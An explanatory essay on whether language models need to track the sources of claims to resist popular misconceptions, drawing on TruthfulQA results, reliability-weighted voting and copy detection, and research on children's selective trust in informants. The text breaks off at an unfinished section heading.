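# Do Language Models Need to Track Sources to Resist Popular Errors?

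## Imitative falsehoods and what tracking sources would mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The models learn from text that people wrote, and people write many false things. An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because people often write it.

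People often guard against popular errors by asking where a claim came from. Someone who grew up hearing that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and later reads in a medical journal that it does not, can weigh the journal against what their family said. Whether a language model needs to do something similar depends on how such errors get into the model, what "tracking sources" involves, and how strictly we interpret "need".

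### Why prediction rewards a common error

To build a language model, developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They then begin pretraining, in which, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and predicts what follows. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the actual continuation more probable. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, trained without labels that mark statements as true or false.

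Accuracy becomes an explicit target only in post-training, the stage that turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes the main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer, and a newer variant rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding.

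The pull towards common errors comes from the quantity that pretraining minimises, the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of the training text and p̂ is the model's own distribution. The loss is the average penalty for giving low probability to text that occurs, and it is lowest when p̂ equals p. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of every 100 passages about the effects of knuckle cracking say it causes arthritis and the other 30 correctly say that nothing happens. A model that gives arthritis a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), while a model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of 1.64. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 70/30 split in the text. If a developer then has the model always output its most likely answer, it will say arthritis every time,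 even though only 70% of the passages did.

Real base models tend to match the frequencies in their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple reason. If scaling a group of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, the loss is not yet at a minimum, and further training should make that correction. They classify copied errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and consider the mechanism too obvious to need a formal treatment. They also note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so pretraining alone does not determine what a finished assistant will answer.

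The knuckle calculation leaves out context, and the text around a claim carries hints about who is writing. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) measures this effect in news articles where annotators had marked event mentions as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. The probability that two mentions from the same article were both false was 0.0009, about twice what it would be if falsehoods were spread independently. One false statement on a page thus makes another more likely, and a model that estimates how truthful the page is will predict it better, though the gain is modest in this corpus, where falsehoods are rare. Whether prediction rewards the common error or the truth therefore depends on which one usually appears in that kind of document. A bare question gives the model little information about what kind of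 document it is in.

The outcome is also unstable during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive saved copies of models from two open families, OLMo3 and Apertus. They gave each copy a prompt of correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or false, then asked it to label surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance rose and collapsed abruptly during training, while ordinary test scores stayed steady. A single pretraining run can evidently produce a model that picks what sounds true and, somewhat later, one that picks what is true. Larger models did better across the wider set of tests, but their performance still swung.

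### What counts as an imitative falsehood

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on a model's training distribution, so that the training objective favours it. The same answer might be an imitative falsehood for a model trained on the open web but not for one trained only on medical journals. The definition sets no threshold for "high", and researchers usually have to infer the likelihood from how models behave.

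Lin and colleagues contrast this with an error of ignorance. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. The model had failed to generalise from the arithmetic in its training text, rather than repeating a common mistake from the web. Making a model larger and training it more should reduce errors like this one, because both bring the model closer to its training distribution. For the same reason, they should make imitative falsehoods more frequent.

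Invented facts are a different problem. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. They prove that a base model would make such errors even if its training text contained no mistakes. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Better knowledge of sources could not fix this, because labeling a document does not supply a date the model never learned.

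Repeating the question helps to tell an invented fact from a copied error. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and separates these from consistently wrong answers that come from training on misconceptions. A more direct method is to check the training text. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts errors by whether that text contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. A corpus may contain both correct and incorrect versions, such as accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place his birth in Kenya. Source tracking can help most in these cases, because the text contains a true claim that the model could give instead.

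Papers differ on whether imitative falsehoods count as hallucinations. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) treats them as one kind of hallucination and gives the example of the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality and tests some hallucinations against the model's training data. By that standard, a faithfully copied misconception would be a failure of factuality only.

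### TruthfulQA and its 2021 results

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to draw out imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing them on the model first. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. For this reason, they also scored whether answers were informative.

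The best model, GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions when its prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful professor who avoids common myths and declines when unsure. With the default prompt, it scored 20%. Most of the gain came from declining to answer, since answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. The human baseline, one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

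Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-3 family, truthfulness fell from 37% for the smallest version to 20% for the largest. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Part of the decline reflects the small models' uninformative answers. Counting only answers that were both true and informative, the largest GPT-3 did slightly better than the smallest, 18% against 14%. But uninformative answers can't explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which is scored on the probabilities a model gives to fixed true and false answers.

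The authors cautioned that some of their questions probably exploit weaknesses that are not imitative. A question that GPT-3 failed might simply have odd syntax. They made three checks:

- GPT-Neo/J, a family of models trained on similar text, also got worse with size, although nobody had filtered the questions against it.
- Changing one to three words turned misconception questions into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these. GPT-3 wrongly placed the origin of fortune cookies in China but got chocolate chip cookies right.
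- Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the scores.

These results make syntax an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. Lin and colleagues conceded that weaknesses tied to meaning are harder to rule out, and none of the checks measures how often the false answers appear in the training text. The scores are now outdated because models with human feedback, web access or more selective training data soon did better, and larger models began to outperform smaller ones again.

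### Three abilities under one name

When asked the TruthfulQA question about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. *Knuckle cracking and hand osteoarthritis* (2011), a study of 215 people, found the disease in 18.1% of those who cracked their knuckles and 21.5% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), a review, also found no link, though one of the studies it covers reported far more joint swelling among people who cracked their knuckles. TruthfulQA's reference answer, that nothing in particular happens, is a little stronger than the evidence, but the arthritis claim has no support.

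Training text might contain a hundred forum posts that repeat the family warning and two medical abstracts that contradict it. Here, "source tracking" could mean any of three abilities.

**Learning-time weighting** means learning a claim more or less strongly depending on who makes it. A model with this ability would shift further towards the abstracts than their number alone warrants. It could then forget where the claim came from and still answer correctly. Ordinary training does not guarantee such a shift. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) concludes that internally consistent misinformation can be harder for models to filter than scattered errors, and the knuckle warning is very consistent.

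**Source memory** is the ability to recall where a claim was learned. A model with this ability could report that the arthritis warning came from forum posts and the denial from medical journals. Source memory does not guarantee truthfulness, since a person can remember hearing the warning from a grandmother and still believe it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can tell where an item in a conversation came from. Accuracy was close to perfect within a single trial, but the pattern of errors changed after a delay. Recalling a source from pretraining is a different task because the document is no longer in the model's context.

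**Answer-time weighing** means judging between claims whose sources are named in the prompt, as when someone pastes in the posts and the abstracts with their origins and asks the question. The model doesn't need a stored belief about knuckles, only a general sense of which sources deserve trust. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies this case with conflicting claims from sources such as newspapers, governments and social media, keeping the claims equally plausible so that the source is the only basis for choosing between them. A model can still misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and fail to use that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) takes this distinction from an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern. A source's credibility also depends on the claim. For example, a mother is a much better authority on what her child ate for breakfast than on osteoarthritis.

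### What "need" could mean

The strongest claim is that source tracking is necessary, so no model without it resists popular errors. One clear counterexample would refute this. Another claim is that source tracking is sufficient, so any model with it resists popular errors. A model that tracks sources but still repeats the errors would refute this. The weakest claim is that source tracking helps, so a model with it does better than an otherwise similar model without it. Testing this takes a controlled comparison, and the size of the difference matters as much as its direction. Each claim needs testing separately for each of the three abilities.

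It is hard to test whether a model needs to track sources, because it may infer sources that nobody has labelled. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the Alpaca model on true answers to TruthfulQA questions, without source labels. Its truthfulness on unrelated questions from the same test rose from 39% to 74% by an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% by human evaluation. This counts against the view that a model needs explicit labels. But Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model had already grouped truthful writers together by common features of their text, which would be a form of source tracking. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning may partly teach the model to answer "no", which is often correct in TruthfulQA.

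People can also track sources on the model's behalf. Developers do this when they filter out unreliable sites before pretraining, and human raters do it when they consult a reference work before marking an answer wrong. A model trained this way might resist the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis without being able to track sources itself. That would show that the model doesn't need to track sources, but it would leave open whether people have to do it instead.

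Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and they can settle different things.

| Evidence | Ability concerned | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models of a learner facing conflicting claims | Learning-time weighting | When knowing the source can improve an answer at all, under stated assumptions |
| Experiments on children and adults | All three | Whether the abilities come apart in people; only an analogy for models |
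| Training on conflicting documents, with and without source labels | Learning-time weighting | Whether labels help, by how much, and whether they are enough |
| Asking models where they learned a claim | Source memory | Whether the ability exists; its value against popular errors needs a further test |
| Prompts that contain documents with named sources | Answer-time weighing | Whether a model uses good sources when it has them |
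| Popular-error tests on models answering from memory, without source labels | None supplied | Whether explicit labels are necessary |

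## When knowing the source beats counting repetitions

Counting how often a claim appears is a sound way to judge it if the people making the claim are equally reliable and reach their views separately. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that, under these conditions, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes more accurate as the group grows, as long as each member is right more than half the time. Popular errors tend to break both conditions, because the people who repeat them often know less than the people who correct them and often heard the error from one another.

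### Weighting sources by reliability

Suppose that a claim is either true or false, that both are equally likely at the outset, and that several sources judge it independently. A source that is right with probability p should then get the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up the weights on each side and choosing the heavier side produces the fewest errors of any rule. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same rule.

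This weighting follows from Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change a probability. If a source is right with probability p, its verdict multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the source's weight is log(p/(1 − p)). A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its support counts against a claim.

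Suppose nine websites repeat the myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis and two deny it. On questions like this, the nine are right 55% of the time and the two 95% of the time.

| Websites | Accuracy | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that repeat the myth | 55% | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| Two that deny it | 95% | 2.94 | 5.89 |

Counting the sources favours the myth by 9 to 2. Weighting them favours the denial by 4.08, which means odds of about 59 to 1, or a 98% probability, that the denial is true. It would take 30 of the weaker websites to outweigh the two better ones.

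Weak sources still have some value. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. If one of the best members decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time, while a vote weighted by reliability is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

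Knowing how reliable each source is doesn't always change the decision. For three people who are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time, counting votes is optimal, because any two who agree are more likely to be right than the third. If the 65% person's accuracy drops to 55%, the most accurate person should decide alone. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* derives the exact conditions under which counting votes gives the same decision as weighting them by accuracy.

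The rule also needs each source's accuracy on the kind of claim in question. Members of a forum might be right about 80% of everyday matters but only 30% of questions where a myth is circulating. Based on their average record, they would get a weight of 1.39, but the correct weight for those questions is −0.85.

### When sources copy one another

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, consider independence the rule's only truly restrictive assumption, since unequal starting odds are easy to estimate. In the earlier example, if each of the hundred forum posts were right 55% of the time and independent of the rest, the rule would favor the posts over the two medical abstracts, each right 95% of the time, by more than a million to one. That confidence would be far too high if most of the posters had picked up the warning from the same few places.

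If eight of the nine websites copied the ninth, the nine count as a single verdict. The odds on the denial then rise from 59 to 1 to about 295 to 1, which makes little difference because the denial was already very likely. Copying matters much more if the nine websites are somewhat more accurate. If each is 70% accurate and they are independent, the myth is 85% likely, but if eight copied the ninth, the denial is more than 99% likely. Accounting for copying can also weaken the denial. If one of the two denying websites copied the other, the probability of the denial in the original example falls from 98% to 76%.

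Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people with correlated judgements as a single bloc, with a weight based on the bloc's accuracy. This requires knowing whose judgements are correlated. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the example of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs that spread across the web. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, describe copying as common in "deep-web" data, which sites keep in databases behind search forms.

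Copiers rarely give credit, so a reader has to infer the copying. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) infer it from shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often give the same true answer because there is only one, but they will seldom make the same mistake independently when many mistakes are possible. For one dataset, Dong and colleagues assumed that each source errs 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible false answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Under these assumptions, each shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, compared with only 1.2 for each shared true answer.

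A shared popular myth is a much weaker sign of copying, because so many people make the same mistake. If a question has only two possible false answers, sharing one multiplies the odds of copying by about 8. One version of Dong and colleagues' model accounts for this by treating a common false answer as weak evidence of copying.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The examples so far took each source's accuracy as given. If someone has checked a source's past answers, the obvious estimate of its accuracy is the share that were correct. Without checked answers, we can still learn something about accuracy from how often sources agree.

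Three independent sources are enough to show how. If two sources with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree on a share a of yes-or-no claims, then

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose the first and second sources agree on 74% of claims, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% fit these figures exactly, but so do accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish three sources that are usually right from three that are usually wrong, so the method has to assume that sources are mostly right.

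Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general method for medical records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true response. It works roughly as follows:

1. Make a first guess at the true answers, for example from the share of observers who gave each one.
2. Estimate each observer's error rates by comparing their answers with the guess.
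3. Estimate the true answers again, giving more weight to observers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes a modern software version with the necessary assumption built into its default settings. The starting assumption is that a rater is right about 60% of the time, though enough data can override this.

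Truth-discovery algorithms apply a similar loop to conflicting data from many sources. Dong and colleagues' version also estimates which sources copied from others. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five, the second about three, and the third about two. The fourth and fifth copied the third, so a majority vote picks the copied error for three of the researchers.

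The algorithm starts by giving every source an accuracy of 80%. After one round, it rates the copied source slightly higher than the perfect one, at 53% against 52%. But the last three sources share several mistakes, so the algorithm discounts their votes. By the eleventh round, it rates the first source at 97% and the third at 40%, and it gets all five employers right.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on lists of book authors from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting was right for 71% of the books. Weighting sources by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. In simulations with many copiers, however, weighting by accuracy without discounting copies did worse than simple voting. A heavily copied source looks accurate because its copies agree with it, so its errors get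 extra weight.

Philosophers have studied a related problem, in which a listener has to judge a claim and the witness at the same time. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, examines why an implausible report can become more convincing when several independent witnesses make it. In the basic version of their model, a witness is either fully reliable or answers at random, and the listener doesn't know which. Suppose the listener thinks a claim is 10% likely and each witness is 50% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable witness asserts the claim half the time. Bayes' theorem then gives these results:

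| Independent witnesses who assert the claim | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that each witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 96% | 64% |

When a witness makes a claim that the listener finds unlikely, the listener loses most of their trust in that witness. The trust returns if more witnesses make the same claim, since several people answering at random are unlikely to all agree. A listener who already believes a myth will therefore distrust the first person who corrects it, even if that person is always right.

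Adjusting trust in a source according to how well its reports fit one's own beliefs may not help much. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated listeners who did this. When the listeners started with no view either way, their beliefs after ten reports were about as accurate as those of listeners who never adjusted their trust.

### When the majority is wrong

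Suppose 10 out of 100 claims are popular myths that most sources repeat. An expert who is right about all 100 agrees with the majority on 90. Someone who follows the crowd agrees with the majority on all 100 but is right about only 90. Scoring sources by their agreement with the majority therefore ranks the follower above the expert.

Turning these scores into weights makes the problem worse. A perfect score would produce an infinite weight, so statisticians often add one success and one failure to each record. The follower then gets a weight of 4.6 and the expert 2.1, enough for one follower to outvote two experts on a disputed claim. Estimating the answers again with these weights yields the same myths, so further rounds don't correct the ranking.

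Dawid and Skene's method has the same problem. Suppose 5 experts answer every question correctly, and 30 followers all give the same wrong answers to ten of the questions. The method assumes that sources err independently, and 5 sources are more likely than 30 to make the same ten mistakes independently. It therefore favors the explanation that the followers are perfect and the experts each made ten mistakes.

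Discounting copies removes the followers' numerical advantage over the experts, but it doesn't show which group is right. Each group shares ten answers that the other rejects, so whichever group the algorithm treats as wrong will look like the one that copied. Language models trained on conflicting documents can learn to trust sources that side with the majority, and children sometimes defer to a majority too.

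Escaping this circle takes evidence that doesn't come from the vote. Checked answers can provide it if they include claims on which the sources disagree. The expert and the follower would score the same on the 90 undisputed claims, but checking a single disputed claim would distinguish them. A random sample of ten claims would miss all ten myths about a third of the time, so checking disputed claims is more efficient. The checker also needs a better way to verify them than asking other people.

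Successful predictions work similarly, because later events supply the answers. Someone who denied the arthritis claim before studies had compared people who crack their knuckles with people who don't would have earned credit when those studies found no link.

Coherence, or how well a set of claims fits together, is weaker evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) argue in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that it should raise confidence when the sources are independent and partially reliable. They imagine a murder case in which one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that is little reason to believe them if the witnesses had a chance to confer. Checking for coherence could still expose a myth that conflicts with well-established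 facts, but it would help little with a myth that fits everything else the listener knows.

A source's good general record offers little protection against an isolated myth, because even an excellent source can be wrong about a particular claim. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources competing with sources that tried to spread false answers. Four of the latter were enough to get one false answer accepted when the source that started it was right about everything else and the others copied most of its entries. Getting five false answers accepted took more than 700 such sources.

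### Knowing the sources does not select the best one

A model that has learned which sources are reliable could use that knowledge to answer correctly. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and this calls for a different calculation. If the model has learned what each kind of source tends to write, its prediction is a mixture:

P(answer | question, context) = Σ P(source | question, context) × P(answer | question, source)

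The sum runs over the kinds of source that might have written the text. The first factor is the probability that a particular kind of source is writing, given the question and the surrounding text. The second is the probability that this kind of source would give the answer. The formula has no term for whether the source is right, and it assumes that the context affects the answer only through what it reveals about the source.

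Suppose that forum posters say knuckle cracking causes arthritis 95% of the time, that medical journals say so 2% of the time, and that a model has learned both rates exactly. If a question with no surrounding text is 90% likely to come from a forum and 10% likely to come from a journal, the model should give the myth a probability of 86%. If surrounding text makes a journal 95% likely, the probability falls to 7%, even though the model's estimates of the two rates are the same.

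If each of the eleven websites is equally likely to have written the text, the mixture gives the myth a probability of 9/11, or 82%. Making the two denying websites more accurate in general would not change this figure. The log-odds rule, which weighs the evidence to estimate what is true, gives the denial a probability of 98%.

Source tracking therefore lets a model select a reliable source, but something else has to make it do so. Post-training might do this by making the model answer as a reliable source would, whatever the question looks like. That would fit Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning result.

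A prompt can also shift the mixture of writers a model imitates, though the careful-professor prompt in TruthfulQA mainly led GPT-3 to decline more questions. The model may not have learned what a professor would say about each myth, or the wording of the questions may still have suggested a less careful writer.

If a model did not track sources at all, P(answer | question, source) would be the same for every source, so changing the apparent source would not change the answer. To correct a myth, developers would have to change the answer itself, for example by removing the myth from the training text or training the model on the correction.

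## How children choose whom to believe

A listener who can check some of a source's answers can judge the source without a majority vote. Young children can do this with everyday words. A 3-year-old can notice, for example, when an adult calls a spoon a duck. Psychologists use such mistakes to study selective trust, the tendency to accept new claims from informants who have been accurate before.

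### The standard experiment

The usual design goes back to *Trust in Testimony*, by Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), who tested 3- and 4-year-olds. It works roughly like this:

1. Two informants name objects that the child already knows. One is always right and the other is always wrong.
2. The experimenter asks the child which informant was better at naming things.
3. The informants give different names to an object the child has never seen. One might call a sprinkler attachment a "dax" and the other a "wug".
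4. The experimenter asks the child what the object is called.

Before step 3, many experimenters also ask the child which informant they would like to ask for the name. A child with no preference would accept the name the accurate informant gave about half the time. Koenig and colleagues found that children who could identify the reliable or unreliable informant then favored the new names the reliable one gave.

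Experimenters usually repeat both names for the new object, and who gave each, just before the final question. The child therefore has to weigh the two sources when answering, but needs to remember very little about who said what. The child also has no earlier belief about the object, whereas they may have heard a popular myth many times before meeting anyone who denies it.

### How many errors children forgive

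Most real informants are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) showed children three pairs of informants who differed in how accurately they named four familiar objects. The table gives the share of trials on which 20 children of each age accepted the more accurate informant's name for a new object.

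| Records of the two informants | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% correct | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% correct | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% correct | 50% | 80% |

The 3-year-olds did no better than chance once the better informant had made a single mistake. Some children objected that both informants were "not very good" at answering. The choice should have been easy under the log-odds rule. With one success and one failure added to each record, an informant with three right answers out of four gets a weight of 0.69, and one with none gets −1.61. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that 3-year-olds distrust anyone who makes an error, while 4-year-olds track who makes more of them. In a second experiment, 4-year-olds also preferred the names given by an informant who was right 75% of the time to those given by one who was right 25% of the time, but 3-year-olds did not.

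Children can favor an accurate informant before they understand that people can hold false beliefs. Eighteen children in the first experiment failed every question on a standard false-belief test but still favored the informant who was always right.

Children's preference for accurate informants also lasts. In *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), children watched an accurate and an inaccurate informant for about two minutes. The 3-year-olds accepted the accurate informant's new words 78% of the time immediately afterwards and 67% of the time a week later. For 4-year-olds, the figures were 80% and 78%. The children had kept an impression of each person, which doesn't require remembering who taught them any particular word.

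*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2019) combined 51 studies of 3- to 6-year-olds and found a medium-to-large preference for knowledgeable informants. 4-year-olds were more likely than 3-year-olds to accept what these informants said. *How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 children, and found no overall change with age in whose words children accepted. Children did get better with age at judging which informant was better and at choosing whom to ask.

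The two reviews' findings are closer than they seem. Sobel and Finiasz included children under three and experiments with only one informant. But in their data too, children under four chose at close to chance when two informants gave conflicting names for a new object. When the informants differed only in accuracy or expertise, children clearly preferred the better one, though on average they accepted that informant's word only 67% of the time.

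### Confidence, familiarity and majorities

A speaker's manner and record can both affect whether children believe them, and the two can conflict. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) showed 96 children aged 4 and 5 two women who disagreed about unfamiliar animals, one speaking confidently and the other hesitantly. Half the children knew nothing else about the women, and they sided with the confident one 59% of the time. The other half had first heard the confident woman make four false claims, such as that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman got the same facts right. These children sided with the confident woman 41% of the time.

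Among children who had heard the false claims, the younger half sided with the confident woman 49% of the time and the older half 32%. The age trend remained when the researchers left out children who couldn't say which woman had been right, so forgetting doesn't explain it. Some of the younger children apparently knew who had the better record but did not use that knowledge.

Children also favor informants for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that children aged 3 to 5 at first preferred a teacher they knew to one they didn't, though older preschoolers switched if the familiar teacher proved inaccurate. Young children tend to prefer speakers with a native accent, but Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) found that 4-year-olds accepted words from the more accurate speaker regardless of her accent.

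Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that young children also expect nice people to be knowledgeable. From the age of three, however, children can choose a person to suit the task, asking someone good at naming toys for a name and someone good at fixing toys for a repair. Tong and colleagues combined experiments in which the more knowledgeable informant was less socially appealing. They found that 3-year-olds showed no preference for the more knowledgeable informant, while 4- to 6-year-olds consistently did.

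For popular errors, the most important social cue is agreement. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed 3- and 4-year-olds films in which a voice asked four women to point out an object, such as "the modi", among three unfamiliar ones. Three women pointed to one object and the fourth pointed to another. Children of both ages chose the majority's object on about 2.7 of four trials, compared with 1.3 expected by chance. The children might have looked where more hands were pointing, so in a second experiment two women pointed with one hand each and a lone dissenter pointed with both. Children still followed the majority.

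The dissenter and one woman from the majority then stayed and gave conflicting names for new objects. The children favored the woman from the majority on about 7 of 11 questions, compared with 5.5 expected by chance. They trusted her because she had agreed with others, although they had no evidence that the majority was right. An algorithm that scores sources by agreement makes the same mistake when it ranks a follower above an expert.

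Following the majority was still reasonable here. The children knew nothing else about the women, who all pointed at the same moment and so gave no sign of copying one another. The dissenter had no record of accuracy, so the experiment did not test whether children would side with a majority against a proven expert.

Young children can also keep believing one person who repeatedly misleads them. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal, Croft and colleagues, 2010), an experimenter hid a sticker, then told some 3-year-olds it was in the wrong place and put an arrow on the wrong place for others. All of them searched there at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the opposite place, but those who heard the claim kept looking where the experimenter told them.

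This bias does not make children believe everything. Woolley and Ghossainy (2013), in *Revisiting the Fantasy–Reality Distinction*, argue from a review of research that children are as likely to doubt as to believe when judging whether unfamiliar things are real. They may reject a true claim because they don't realize how little they know about the subject.

Paying attention to accuracy can also mislead children. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* reports a 2025 field experiment by Mou, Mu and colleagues in which a woman entered a kindergarten room, named a child's parents, and invited the child to her car for a gift. Among the 5- and 6-year-olds, 7 out of 15 left with her when she got the names right, and 1 out of 15 when she got them wrong. Most 3- and 4-year-olds left in both cases, with no significant difference. The older children took correct names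 as a reason to trust her, though a stranger with bad intentions could easily have learned them.

### When children learn about the informant afterwards

In the standard experiment, children learn which speaker is accurate before they hear the new word. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) reversed the order for 42 five-year-olds. Two speakers each claimed that a different object was the "Mido". The children then heard one speaker name familiar things correctly and the other name them incorrectly.

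When the experimenter asked which object was the Mido, 69% of the children chose the one that the reliable speaker had named. When the speakers were out of view and the objects had been rearranged, 74% chose it. Of the 17 children who explained their first choice by mentioning the speakers' reliability, 16 had chosen the reliable speaker's object, compared with 13 of the other 25.

The reversal was designed to test a simpler explanation of selective trust. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that children pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see, and so learn more from that speaker later. That extra attention can't explain why children favor the reliable speaker's claim when they heard it before either speaker had a track record. The children who chose the reliable speaker's object had also looked at the two speakers for almost the same time, about 28 seconds each.

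Schütte and colleagues also ran the task in the usual order, and 30 of the 39 children who made a choice picked the reliable speaker's object. This replicated the standard finding under a preregistered analysis plan. *I Don't Believe What You Said Before* (Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel, 2020) used a single speaker and also found that preschoolers discounted her earlier words after she proved inaccurate.

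To revise a belief in this way, a child has to remember who made the claim. Schütte and colleagues checked this by asking children which speaker had called which object a Mido, and excluded those who couldn't answer. Their results therefore come only from five-year-olds who still remembered the source a few minutes later.

### What children remember about their sources

Children often find it harder to remember where a belief came from. In *Knowing How You Know* (1988), Gopnik and Graf let children aged 3 to 5 find out what was in a drawer by looking, by being told, or by working it out from a clue. The 3-year-olds often had trouble saying how they knew, even right after finding out. In *Children's Understanding of Knowledge Acquisition* (1994), Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett taught preschoolers new facts and asked how long they had known them. Many children, especially the 4-year-olds, said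 they had known the facts for a long time.

Other experiments test whether children can use information about a source without being able to report it. The children play a game with a hidden toy, in which a person can learn the toy's color only by looking and its softness only by touching. *Gaining knowledge via other minds* reports that 3- and 4-year-olds believed an adult about the color only if she had seen the toy, and about the softness only if she had felt it. Whitcombe and Robinson (2000) used such a game and also asked the children how they knew the answer. The children were better at deciding whether to believe the adult than at reporting whether they had seen, felt or heard the answer.

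Children also have some practical grasp of how they know things. Robinson, Haigh and Nurmsoo (2008), in *Children's working understanding of knowledge sources*, asked 3- to 5-year-olds how confident they were of a hidden toy's identity. The answers of all but some 3-year-olds showed what the researchers call a "working understanding" of where their knowledge came from.

### Does weighing develop before source memory?

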